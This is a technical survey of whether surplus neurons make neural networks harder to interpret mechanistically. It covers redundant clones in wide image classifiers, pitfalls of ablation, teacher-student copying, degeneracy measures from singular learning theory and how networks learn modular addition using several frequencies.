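# Does excess model capacity make learned algorithms harder to interpret?

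## Capacity, redundancy and what it means to interpret a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses a large set of adjustable numbers to turn inputs into outputs. A training procedure sets these numbers by starting from random values and changing them little by little until the outputs fit a collection of examples. The trained network may sort photographs or continue a text very well, yet its developers usually cannot explain how. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by studying the network's internals. Its working assumption is that the trained numbers implement an algorithm and that different parts of the network perform different steps of it, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

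Developers often build networks with more neurons and connections than a task requires, because larger networks tend to make fewer errors even when smaller ones can already fit every training example. This surplus could make the learned algorithm harder to recover if it spreads one function over many parts, none of which shows what the whole does. But it could also be harmless, or even helpful, if it lets the network keep unrelated things separate.

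### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a separate number, called a weight, then adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. This function's output is the neuron's activation. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers. Those in one layer receive the same inputs and pass their activations to the next layer. The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it or, in image networks, the number of channels. A channel is one pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image.

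Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude use an architecture called the transformer, which has a few more kinds of parts. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial numbers and everything the earlier layers have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare the stream to a communication channel because the layers exchange information through it and it does no processing itself.

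Attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks do the processing. An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's, for instance from a name early in a sentence to a later point where the name helps predict the next word. Each attention layer has many heads, which work independently. An MLP block contains ordinary neurons and processes each token's numbers separately.

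Engineers design a network's neurons, heads and blocks. Researchers also need units of meaning, which they call features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the fact that a word names a colour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour that goes with it. A feature can be represented by a single neuron, but it is often a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons.

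A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. Elhage and colleagues found a simple case in small transformers, where attention heads in two layers work together to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. To test whether a part belongs to a circuit, researchers ablate it, which means switching it off or fixing it at an average value, and see how the output changes. A part matters if the behaviour fails without it, but it may also matter when nothing changes, because networks can be redundant, with several components doing work that fewer could do. Much of the difficulty redundancy causes comes from wrongly concluding that such parts don't matter.

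### Capacity and excess capacity

A network's capacity is how much it can represent, which depends mainly on its number of neurons and weights. Excess capacity is any capacity beyond what the network needs to reach a given performance on a given task. The same network can therefore have excess capacity for one task and too little for another, or enough to reach 90% accuracy on a task but not 99%.

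One extreme case is the toy network that He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. It adds two numbers modulo 23, as if on a clock with 23 hours, so 20 plus 5 gives 2. The task has only 529 possible pairs of inputs, but the network had 512 neurons, each with 23 input weights and 23 output weights, or about 23,500 weights in all. After training, each neuron's weights traced a wave of a single frequency, and the 512 neurons shared just 11 frequencies.

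*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that two neurons suffice for exact modular addition if each passes its sum through a sine wave, which repeats at regular intervals just as remainders do. The proof does not cover the ReLU neurons that He and colleagues used. The paper also derives a minimum width for ReLU networks, (m − p)/(p + 2) when adding m numbers modulo p, but for two numbers and a modulus of 23 the formula gives a negative width and so rules nothing out. The exact surplus of neurons in the 512-neuron network is therefore unknown, though it is almost certainly very large.

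A language model trained on web text, by contrast, has to handle grammar, arithmetic, programming languages and the names of minor football clubs, and pass all of this through the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions (entries in each token's list). Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to 1, and about as many neurons follow. These counts don't measure a shortage, but they show how a model with billions of weights could still be short of room at a particular place.

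"Overparameterized" is a narrower term, meaning that a network has more than enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. A network can be overparameterized for a small dataset and still be too small to perform well on the wider task the data came from.

Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, made an early attempt to put a number on the surplus. They started from a classical quantity, the empirical Rademacher complexity:

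R = E[ sup over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Here the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the n training examples with their labels, and each σᵢ is a random +1 or −1. The supremum picks out, from the class of networks, the function h whose values line up best with the random signs. E is the average over many draws of the signs. A class has high capacity if its functions can line up with any noise. Graf and colleagues could not compute R directly for deep networks, so they derived an upper bound that depends on how strongly each layer can amplify differences between its inputs and how far its weights have moved from their starting values. They then trained an 18-layer image network while limiting both quantities, and looked for the tightest limits that did not raise the error on test images.

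| Image dataset | Capacity bound, ordinary training | Capacity bound, constrained training | Test error, ordinary and constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 24% and 21% |
| CIFAR100 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 54% and 52% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 8.9 × 10⁸ | 62% and 62% |

The datasets run from easiest to hardest. By this measure, the surplus was very large, and it was largest on the hardest task, because the bound grew with difficulty under ordinary training but stayed roughly similar across tasks in the constrained networks. The size of the surplus depends heavily on the measure, though. Graf and colleagues also computed a bound that depends on the number of parameters, and on CIFAR10 it fell only from 880 to 780. The constrained training removed no neurons or weights. The experiment measured the size of the weights and the error rates, so it doesn't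 show whether the constrained networks were any easier to interpret. Interpretability research mostly varies the number of neurons or nonzero weights instead.

### Four meanings of "harder to interpret"

The field has no agreed yardstick for success. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in mechanistic interpretability do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". The complaint that a network is hard to interpret can mean at least four things:

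- there are more parts to read;
- each part is harder to describe;
- several explanations fit equally well;
- tests such as ablation give wrong answers.

Having more parts to read means more work. It can be a lot more, since tracing a mechanism already takes considerable computation and researchers' time in models of moderate size. But the added difficulty is not necessarily conceptual. In the modular-addition network, sorting the 512 neurons by frequency gives 11 groups of about 46, and each neuron follows a simple formula. The effort goes into discovering that the neurons can be sorted this way.

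Even a network with few neurons can have parts that are hard to describe. The standard example is the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several apparently unrelated things. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two concepts and changing its activation also affects the behaviour connected with both. No short phrase sums up what such a neuron does, and an explanation that mentions only one of its roles will fail on inputs that involve the other. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads.

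Researchers can also describe every part of a network clearly and still not know which account of the whole is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this with networks small enough to search exhaustively or nearly so. Each network had two inputs and two hidden layers of equal width, and learned a logic gate such as XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. They looked for circuits that reproduce the gate perfectly on their own, then counted the consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as simpler gates. As the width increased from 2 to 5 neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. These are undercounts, because the search skipped circuits that used more than about 70% of the network.

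Some of that growth occurs because a larger network contains far more subsets to test. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the number of valid explanations could have fallen instead if the wider networks had left most of their neurons idle. Their other experiment bears more directly on excess capacity. They fixed the width at 3 and trained networks on one to four gates at once, and the number of valid explanations fell as the number of gates rose. The hidden layers stayed the same size, so networks trained on more gates had less spare capacity. Networks this small are weak evidence about language models. Méloux and colleagues also allow for the view that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control behaviour, even if it isn't the only valid one.

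A wrong test result is worse than an ambiguous one, because the researcher may not notice the error. If two parts of a network can each do the same job, ablating either one alone changes little, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither is involved. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random set of about 100 of the 512 neurons in an image classifier's last hidden layer and silenced the rest without retraining. The network still classified nearly all of its training images correctly. Ablating the neurons one by one would probably have made every one of them look dispensable. Ablation can also make an uninvolved part look important. Sharkey and colleagues warn that such interventions can push a network into states it never encountered in training, where it may behave oddly for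 reasons unrelated to the part's normal role.

### Two opposed intuitions

One intuition is that once a network has learned everything useful for its task, training fills any further neurons with copies of what it already represents. Doimo and colleagues propose that in wide image classifiers, extra neurons learn new features up to some critical width, and beyond it they form clones, groups that carry the same information up to independent noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, likewise lists redundant pathways among the ways a model may carry out a task. If duplication is the main effect of excess capacity, surplus neurons add parts to interpret, allow more rival explanations and make ablations less trustworthy, and the remedy is to make the network smaller.

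The other intuition is that too little capacity makes a network harder to interpret. A network with more features to represent than neurons to hold them must leave some out or make unrelated features share neurons, which makes those neurons polysemantic. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) uses "capacity" in a different sense, for the fraction of a dimension that a single feature receives. These fractions cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. In its model, many features get either a whole dimension or none, depending on how much they matter for the task, so scarcity does not always lead to sharing. Features share only where giving slightly more capacity to any of them would reduce the error equally. Still, on this view the worst obstacle to interpretation is that each part is hard to describe, and the remedy is to give the network more room. Superposition,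 the hypothesis that networks overlap many features in few dimensions, extends the idea to large language models.

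## How wide layers duplicate what they have learned

Several neurons can share the job of one without changing the network's output at all. Take the function ReLU(x) of a single number x. Suppose a layer has k neurons, and neuron i multiplies x by a positive input weight aᵢ, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by an output weight bᵢ. Since ReLU(aᵢx) equals aᵢ ReLU(x) for any positive aᵢ, the whole layer computes

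Σ bᵢ ReLU(aᵢx) = (Σ aᵢbᵢ) ReLU(x)

and its output is correct whenever the products aᵢbᵢ add up to 1. All three of these layers meet that condition:

| Layer | Output after ablating one neuron | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, a = b = 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Four copies, all weights ½ | ¾ ReLU(x) | 2 | 4 |
| Two neurons with products 2 and −1 | −ReLU(x) or 2 ReLU(x) | 6 | about 4.8 |

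If a single neuron computes a function, ablating it destroys the function, so its role is obvious. If four copies contribute equally, ablating one removes only a quarter of the output. With a hundred copies the loss would be 1%, and a researcher who ignores small effects would dismiss every neuron in the layer. Ablating all the copies together would reveal what they do, but the researcher has to know which neurons are copies of each other.

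Ordinary training does not push copies of a neuron to merge. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and acts roughly as a penalty on the sum of squared weights. With k equal copies, each weight is 1/√k, so the sum of squares is 2 however many copies there are. Weight decay does work against neurons that partly cancel each other, like the pair in the last row. An L1 penalty, which applies to the sum of absolute weights, favors merging copies because that sum is 2√k, which is lowest for a single neuron.

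### Clones in image classifiers

The example shows that duplication is possible and that weight decay doesn't prevent it. Doimo and colleagues tested whether duplication happens in trained networks by silencing all but a random subset, or chunk, of the neurons in the last hidden layer. They measured the error for 500 random chunks at each of several sizes. One task was to decide whether a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset is odd or even. The others were to sort small photographs into the 10 classes of CIFAR10 or the 100 classes of CIFAR100.

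| Task | Network | Neurons in last hidden layer | Critical chunk size | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST parity | 5-layer fully connected | 512 | about 50 | 2 |
| CIFAR10 | Wide-ResNet-28 | 512 | about 100 | 12 |
| CIFAR100 | Wide-ResNet-28 | 1,024 | about 200 | 14 |

Above the critical size, a chunk does about as well as a full network trained at the same width. Its error approaches that of an ensemble of 20 of the widest networks, and the remaining gap shrinks as width to the power −1/2, so four times as many neurons halve it. Averaging independent measurements reduces noise at the same rate, so Doimo and colleagues infer that the extra neurons form clones that differ only by noise. Below the critical size, the error falls faster because each extra neuron still adds something new. A fourth network, a DenseNet40 trained on CIFAR10, behaved the same way.

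They checked the inference by fitting a linear formula that predicts the activation of every neuron in the layer from the activations in a chunk. When the chunk was above the critical size, the predictions were nearly perfect, and the small remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between neurons, as independent noise would be. Smaller chunks left larger, correlated errors, a sign that they were missing real features.

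Doimo (2022), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a doctoral thesis made public in 2025, revisits these experiments and counts the clones by dividing the layer's width by the critical size. This gives about 10 clones in the digit network and 5 in each of the others. The counts are rough, since another part of the thesis puts the clone size for CIFAR10 at 64 neurons, not 100. Doimo attributes the clones to the layer's low intrinsic dimension, meaning the number of coordinates needed to describe where the activations lie. The task largely fixes this number, so a wider layer encodes the same information with more neurons.

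Clones appeared only in networks that were trained with weight decay and reached zero training error. When Doimo and colleagues trained the same architectures on CIFAR10 without weight decay, the reconstruction errors stayed correlated and the power law disappeared. In the main CIFAR10 run, the correlations fell for about 160 passes through the data, at which point the network classified every training image correctly. Over the next 20 passes, chunks of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero training error, and the full network's test error fell from 4.8% to 3.9%.

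Some very large layers have no clones because they fail the second condition. Doimo and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, with up to 8,192 neurons in the last hidden layer, four times the usual number. The widest network still misclassified about 8% of its training images and had no clones, and 4,096 of its neurons were not enough to reproduce the rest. By the definition used here, this layer had little or no excess capacity for ImageNet. The next word in web text is rarely certain, so language models trained on it don't approach zero training error either. These results therefore give little reason to expect complete clones in them.

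The width of the other layers matters too. When Doimo and colleagues kept the last layer of a DenseNet40 at 128 neurons and widened the rest, redundancy still appeared. About 16 neurons were enough to form a clone, compared with about 350 in the unrestricted version. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network left its test error roughly constant.

The chunk test doesn't show whether each neuron represents one feature or a blend of several, which matters for interpretability. Suppose a 512-neuron layer represents 12 features and has about 40 neurons dedicated to each. A random 100 neurons will almost certainly cover all 12. But the test would give the same result if every neuron carried its own blend of the 12 features, because 100 different blends are more than enough to recover them. Dedicated neurons only make the layer larger, since a researcher can sort them into 12 groups and describe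 each group once. If the neurons carry blends, none of them has a simple description.

### Redundancy without complete clones

Looser kinds of redundancy are more common than clones. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) counted prunable units and redundant units in image classifiers between a quarter and four times their standard width. They estimated the number of prunable units by ablating units at random until 20% of the network's answers changed. They called a unit redundant if a weighted sum of other units' activity explained at least 95% of the variation in its own. Doubling the width more than doubled the number of both kinds in all but two cases.

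These results are compatible with the narrow conditions for clones. A clone has to reproduce the whole layer and fit the training data on its own, whereas these counts of surplus units allow some loss, so a network can have many dispensable neurons without containing a complete spare copy of the layer. The surplus units appeared under a wide range of conditions. Weight decay made only a modest difference, and the units appeared even in networks that had memorised random labels. Casper and colleagues also found them in networks trained on ImageNet.

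A unit can also be redundant without being prunable. Casper and colleagues show this with a construction much like the last row of the ReLU table. Two identical neurons with output weights 5 and −4 have the same combined effect as one neuron with an output weight of 1. Removing the second makes the output five times too large, and removing the first gives it the wrong sign and makes it four times too large. Ablation therefore makes both look essential, though a single neuron could replace them. Weight decay penalizes such large opposing weights, so they probably matter less in practice than copies that contribute equally.

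Language models show a comparable surplus in their text embeddings, the lists of numbers that some of them produce to summarise a passage. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita, Takeshita et al., 2025) reports that deleting up to half of the numbers at random reduced performance by less than 10% across 6 models and 26 tasks. The surplus depends on the model and the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) reports that two models classified texts almost as well with only 8 numbers, 0.2% of the original count. Retrieval, or finding relevant documents, was more sensitive, and another model, E5-large, lost about 13 points when its embeddings were cut to 128 numbers.

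Developers train some embedding models so that the first part of the list is useful by itself, which would explain part of this robustness. However, *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites evidence that models without such training are also robust to the cuts. Takeshita and colleagues reject another explanation, that the models use the available space ineffectively. A surplus also need not be spread evenly across an embedding. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) reports that, in models that match images with captions, removing particular "noise" directions from the embeddings did not reduce accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions usually did.

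### Students that copy their teachers

Nobody knows the smallest network that could replace a given image classifier, so researchers also study duplication on tasks where they do know the smallest network. In a teacher-student experiment, a small network with fixed weights (the teacher) labels a set of inputs, and a wider network (the student) trains on those labels.

In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) trained a student network with 5 hidden neurons on labels from a teacher with 2. Both used an S-shaped activation function. After training, two of the student's neurons had nearly the same input weights as one teacher neuron, and the other three matched the other teacher neuron. Within each group, the output weights added up to roughly the teacher's, much like the split ReLU. The copies were useful because the labels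 contained added random noise, and a student with several copies averages several noisy estimates of the same teacher neuron. For a teacher with one neuron and a small learning rate, their theory predicts an error proportional to 1/K, where K is the number of student neurons.

This pattern depended on the training set-up and the activation function. When Goldt and colleagues fixed all the output weights at 1, several student neurons could no longer split one teacher neuron's output between them. The surplus neurons fitted label noise instead, and the error grew in proportion to their number. In students with ReLU activations, the neurons did not divide into neat groups, and each overlapped only partly with the teacher's neurons. Goldt and colleagues attribute this to how easily a sum of ReLU neurons can be rewritten with a different number of them. The image classifiers in the chunk experiments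 also use ReLU, so their redundancy may consist largely of partly overlapping neurons rather than copies.

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) prove in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that copying is unavoidable in one idealised case. If a student with one hidden layer matches its teacher exactly, and the teacher could not compute the same function with fewer neurons, then the input weights of every teacher neuron must appear in at least one student neuron. The output weights of those copies must sum to the teacher's. Any remaining neurons either have zero output weight or form groups that share the same input weights and cancel out. The proof assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, and unlimited data covering every possible input.

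The same paper shows that a single extra neuron can connect weight settings that would otherwise be separate. If a function needs three neurons, a three-neuron network can implement it with 6 separate settings of the weights, one for each ordering of the neurons. A four-neuron network has 60 continuous families of settings, all of them connected. A path between them can begin with a spare neuron whose output weight is zero. Its input weights can change freely until they match those of a working neuron. The output weight can then shift gradually from the working neuron to its copy, until the original is the spare one. The network computes the same function throughout, but halfway through this shift both neurons contribute to it, so their shared part of the computation can't be attributed to just one of them.

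### Merging the copies back together

If surplus neurons are copies or cancelling groups, it should be possible to clear them away. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, devised a procedure that does this and also works with ReLU. They had to deal with more kinds of surplus neuron, including ones that add only a constant. ReLU neurons with opposite input weights can also combine into a straight line, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. The procedure has four steps:

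1. Widen the student until training brings its error close to zero.
2. Train several students of that width from different random starting weights.
3. Pool their neurons and cluster them by input weights. Copies of a teacher neuron turn up in most of the students, while other surplus neurons point in arbitrary directions.
4. Keep one neuron from each large, tight cluster, repeat the process for any later layers, and fine-tune the result.

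Martinelli and colleagues built 150 artificial teacher networks, most of them hard to imitate, and recovered 118 of them from student networks four times as wide. In 111 of those cases, they also found the exact number of neurons. For one teacher with four hidden neurons, none of the 20 students they trained at the same size reached zero error, but they recovered the teacher exactly from students at least twice as wide. This counts against simply training a smaller network from the start, because spare neurons can help training find a small solution that it would otherwise miss.

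The procedure was less exact for networks trained on real images. It recovered a 256-neuron digit classifier with less than 1% too many neurons, but its reconstruction of a 64-neuron ReLU network trained on CIFAR10 was 1.92 times too large. Martinelli and colleagues tested only small networks, since driving the error low enough in larger ones takes too much computation. Even a perfectly recovered network is only as readable as the teacher, because any neurons that are polysemantic in the teacher are also polysemantic in the recovered network.

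### When no neuron specialises

Copying requires neurons to change enough during training to learn something. In very wide networks they may not have to. Suppose a network with m hidden neurons computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ bᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x)

where wᵢ is the list of input weights of neuron i. Suppose also that training has to change the output by about 1. If every neuron's term in the sum shifts by a small amount δ in the helpful direction, the output changes by √m × δ, so a δ of 1/√m is enough. With 10,000 neurons, each one has to shift by only about 0.01. The network can learn the task while every neuron stays close to its random starting point.

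Theorists call this the lazy regime. Since the weights barely move, a linear approximation describes the whole of training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, θ is the current weights, and the gradient ∇f measures how the output responds to a small change in each weight. In the limit of infinite width, training becomes equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts an output from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. This similarity measure is fixed at the start, and Goldt and colleagues say the process involves no feature learning.

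Whether a network is lazy depends on how its output is scaled as well as on its width. If the factor in front of the sum is 1/m instead of 1/√m, the required shift is about 1 at any width, so each neuron has to change substantially. This is one version of the feature-learning regime. Goldt and colleagues note that redundant neurons much like those in their five-neuron student also appear in theoretical work on infinitely wide networks of this type.

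The distinction matters because lazy training would be close to a worst case for interpretability. Each neuron's weights would be mostly the random values they started with. Ablating one neuron would have almost no effect, and there would be no copies to merge. But the networks in the experiments above don't seem to have trained this way. Doimo and colleagues place their image classifiers in the feature-learning regime. The modular-addition network cannot have been lazy either, because the weights of its 512 neurons started out random and ended up forming clean waves.

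### Counting the directions that matter

Copies, cancelling groups and rescaled weights are forms of degeneracy, the freedom to change weights without changing what the network computes. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that this freedom is a central obstacle to reverse-engineering networks. They draw on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the weights produce the same function.

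The theory measures degeneracy with a number called the local learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained ones whose loss, or training error, is less than ε above the minimum. Then

λ = lim(ε→0) ε · d log V(ε)/dε

If V(ε) shrinks in proportion to εᵖ, λ is p. Suppose the loss grows as the square of one weight's distance from its best value. That weight can then range over an interval proportional to ε^(1/2), so it contributes ½ to λ. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. In this simple case, 2λ is the number of weights that affect the loss, and a lower λ means more degeneracy.

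In the ReLU example, the squared error is proportional to (Σ aᵢbᵢ − 1)², so it depends on only one combination of the weights, and λ is ½. The effective number of parameters is therefore 1 for both the single neuron, which has two weights, and the four copies, which have eight.

In real networks, training usually stops short of an exact minimum, and two quite different functions can have the same average loss. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered and the original network. They also keep ε at a chosen tolerance instead of letting it shrink to zero, so that tiny differences count as noise. Twice the resulting λ is the network's effective parameter count. They leave open how to set the tolerance, but suggest that the variation between networks trained from different random starts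 could guide the choice.

They then identify three sources of degeneracy inside a network. The activations in a layer may be linearly dependent, as they nearly are when clones exist. Later layers may not respond to changes in some directions. The third source is synchronised neurons, which are ReLU neurons that switch on for exactly the same inputs, even if their activations differ. These cause the most trouble for someone trying to interpret the network.

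Suppose two synchronised neurons have activations p and q, each with a clear meaning. The network could replace them with neurons whose activations are p + q and p + 2q. The next layer can recover the originals, because 2(p + q) − (p + 2q) = p and (p + 2q) − (p + q) = q. The output stays the same, but both neurons now respond to a mixture. The layer contains no copies, so merging or deleting neurons would not separate p from q. The researcher has to find the right combinations of neurons. Attention heads that always attend to the same tokens allow similar mixing.

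Bushnaq and colleagues propose describing the network in a way that ignores all these freedoms. They show that, in fully connected ReLU networks with exact degeneracy, a suitable choice of directions removes at least one interaction between neighbouring layers for each degree of freedom that comes from dependent activations or synchronised neurons. This gives limited support to their claim that unused directions obscure structure, because exact degeneracy is rare in trained networks and they assume, plausibly, that fewer interactions make a mechanism easier to understand. Methods that decompose a network's weights into separate components are one attempt to put their proposal into practice.

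Their argument also means that degeneracy does not indicate a complicated algorithm. Singular learning theory predicts that training favours more degenerate solutions and that these generalise better. A network that has learned something simple may therefore have especially many ways of encoding it, most of them hard to interpret.

### When duplication is only bulk

Whether duplication hides a mechanism depends largely on whether a researcher can find the groups of duplicate neurons without already knowing what they do. In Goldt and colleagues' experiment, the five-neuron student's neurons fall into two groups, with nearly identical input weights within each group. One description therefore covers each group, and ablating a whole group reveals its role. As in the modular-addition network, duplication makes the student larger but not harder to interpret.

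Sorting neurons fails when they carry different blends of the same features. The redundancy then belongs to the layer as a whole, so a researcher has to look for meaningful directions instead of matching neurons. Lazy training would be a more extreme case, because the random starting weights would far outweigh what each neuron had learned.

Casper and colleagues tested whether surplus units make wide networks harder to read. They generated the pictures that most strongly activated individual units in narrow and wide image classifiers. They then measured how much neighbouring pixels differed, on the assumption that smoother pictures are easier to interpret. In one architecture, the wide version had 16 times as many channels per layer as the narrow one. The narrow and wide networks differed in some layers, but the narrow ones were not consistently more interpretable.

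Smoothness is a rough proxy for meaning, since a smooth picture may still show nothing a person could name. But this result is evidence against the idea that surplus width reliably makes individual units less clear. The test examined one unit at a time, so it could not detect the problem in the four-neuron ReLU layer, where every neuron is perfectly readable but ablating any one of them understates what the group does.

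## Modular addition: one algorithm run many times in parallel

Researchers understand modular addition better than almost any other algorithm that neural networks have learned, so it is a good test case for what extra neurons do. The neurons of a network trained on this task usually fall into groups that perform the same calculation, each with a different setting. These groups look like the clones in wide image classifiers, but they are not interchangeable, because each group separates the right answer from wrong answers that another group barely separates from it.

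### Adding numbers on circles

Adding two numbers modulo p, written (a + b) mod p, amounts to adding two angles on a clock with p hours. The networks do something similar on several circles at once. Each circle has a frequency k, a whole number from 1 to (p − 1)/2 when p is odd, and the number t sits at the point

(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p))

At frequency 1, the numbers sit around the circle in their usual order, and other frequencies put them in a different order. If p is 23 and k is 5, adding 1 to a number moves it 5/23 of the way round. Its closest neighbours on the circle are the numbers that differ from it by 9, because 9 × 5 = 45 steps is one step short of two full turns (46 steps).

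The network gives each possible answer c a score and picks the answer with the highest one. A circle of frequency k contributes

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

to the score of c. For a prime p such as 23, this equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, credit Nanda and colleagues with discovering this method in a small transformer.

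### Why one frequency is not enough

The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. With p = 23 and frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1. The answers that are off by 1 score cos(2π/23), or about 0.963, so the margin is only 0.037. Every other single frequency gives the same margin, but different wrong answers score highest. At frequency 5, they are the answers that are off by 9.

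That difference makes a second frequency useful. Suppose the right answer is 12. Frequency 1 gives nearly equal scores to 11, 12 and 13, while frequency 5 gives nearly equal scores to 3, 12 and 21. Only 12 scores high on both, so adding the two scores raises the margin to 0.83.

With all 11 frequencies, the right answer scores 11 and every wrong answer scores exactly −1/2. For a wrong answer, the 23 cosines for k = 0 to 22 belong to evenly spaced points on a circle, so they add up to 0. The k = 0 term is 1, so the other 22 add up to −1. Those 22 terms form 11 equal pairs, because k and 23 − k give the same cosine. The 11 frequencies include one term from each pair, so their cosines add up to −1/2.

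| Frequencies used, p = 23 | Score of right answer | Highest wrong score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.037 |
| 1 and 5 | 2 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| All except one | 10 | 0.49 | 9.5 |
| All 11 | 11 | −0.5 | 11.5 |

The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so a margin of m makes the right answer e^m times as likely as the next most likely answer. This ratio is 1.04 with one frequency and about 99,000 with all 11. Scaling up the weights to make a single frequency's signal 11 times as strong would raise the margin to only 0.41, a ratio of about 1.5. The extra frequencies therefore help the network separate the right answer from the others, even though each runs the same calculation.

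### Hundreds of noisy neurons

Individual neurons follow the formula for a circle only roughly. In the 512-neuron network that He and colleagues trained for p = 23, the wave in each neuron's weights has not only a frequency but also a phase, φ, which says where it starts. The phase of the output weights is always twice that of the input weights. If a neuron squares its input, which is easier to analyse than ReLU, its contribution to the score of answer c is proportional to

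cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

where w is 2πk/23. Only the first term in the square brackets points to the right answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase and can be three times as large, so a single neuron often favours a wrong answer. But the phases within each frequency group are spread almost evenly round the circle. When the network adds up the group, the unwanted terms cancel and the useful one accumulates. He and colleagues call this majority voting.

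Cancelling the noise takes few neurons. In the squaring version, three neurons per frequency are enough if their phases are 60 degrees apart, because both unwanted terms then sum to zero. That makes 33 neurons for all 11 frequencies, so most of the 512 would be surplus. ReLU neurons produce further, weaker noise terms that take more neurons to cancel. The spacing doesn't have to be exact. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random phases gives the right answer with a probability that tends to 1 as its width grows.

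The squaring version is a reasonable substitute for the trained network. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring after training, accuracy stayed at 100%. Accuracy also held up when they used the absolute value, but it fell to about 4%, no better than chance, with x or x³. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the evenly spread phases cancel the x/2 term.

To separate the value of extra frequencies from that of extra neurons, He and colleagues set the weights of 128-neuron networks directly from the formulas and varied only how many frequencies the neurons shared. Guessing evenly among the 23 answers would give a loss of about 3.1.

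| Frequencies shared by 128 neurons | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Phases matter as much. With all 11 frequencies but phases confined to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.8, worse than guessing.

Even with perfect cancellation, the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2) shrinks a group's contribution when a and b lie far apart on its circle. Summing over all frequencies then produces two false peaks, at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 8, the right answer is 11, but 6 and 16 also get raised scores. He and colleagues derive a formula for these peaks. On the scale of the first table, the peaks reduce the margin from 11.5 to 5.75 whenever a and b differ, which is still ample.

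*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern of single frequencies, aligned phases and an even spread in a more general task, where the network adds pairs of remainders, such as one modulo 3 and one modulo 5.

### Competition between frequencies, and grokking

Nothing in the training procedure assigns frequencies to neurons. Each neuron starts with random weights, which contain a little of all 11 frequencies. He and colleagues show that, while the weights are small, each frequency in a neuron grows independently of the others, roughly according to

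dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt = pα² cos D

Here α and β are the sizes of its input and output waves, and D is the gap between the output phase and twice the input phase. Waves grow faster when they are larger and when the gap is smaller. Growth also closes the gap, which speeds up further growth. The frequency that happens to start with large waves and a small gap therefore comes to dominate the neuron.

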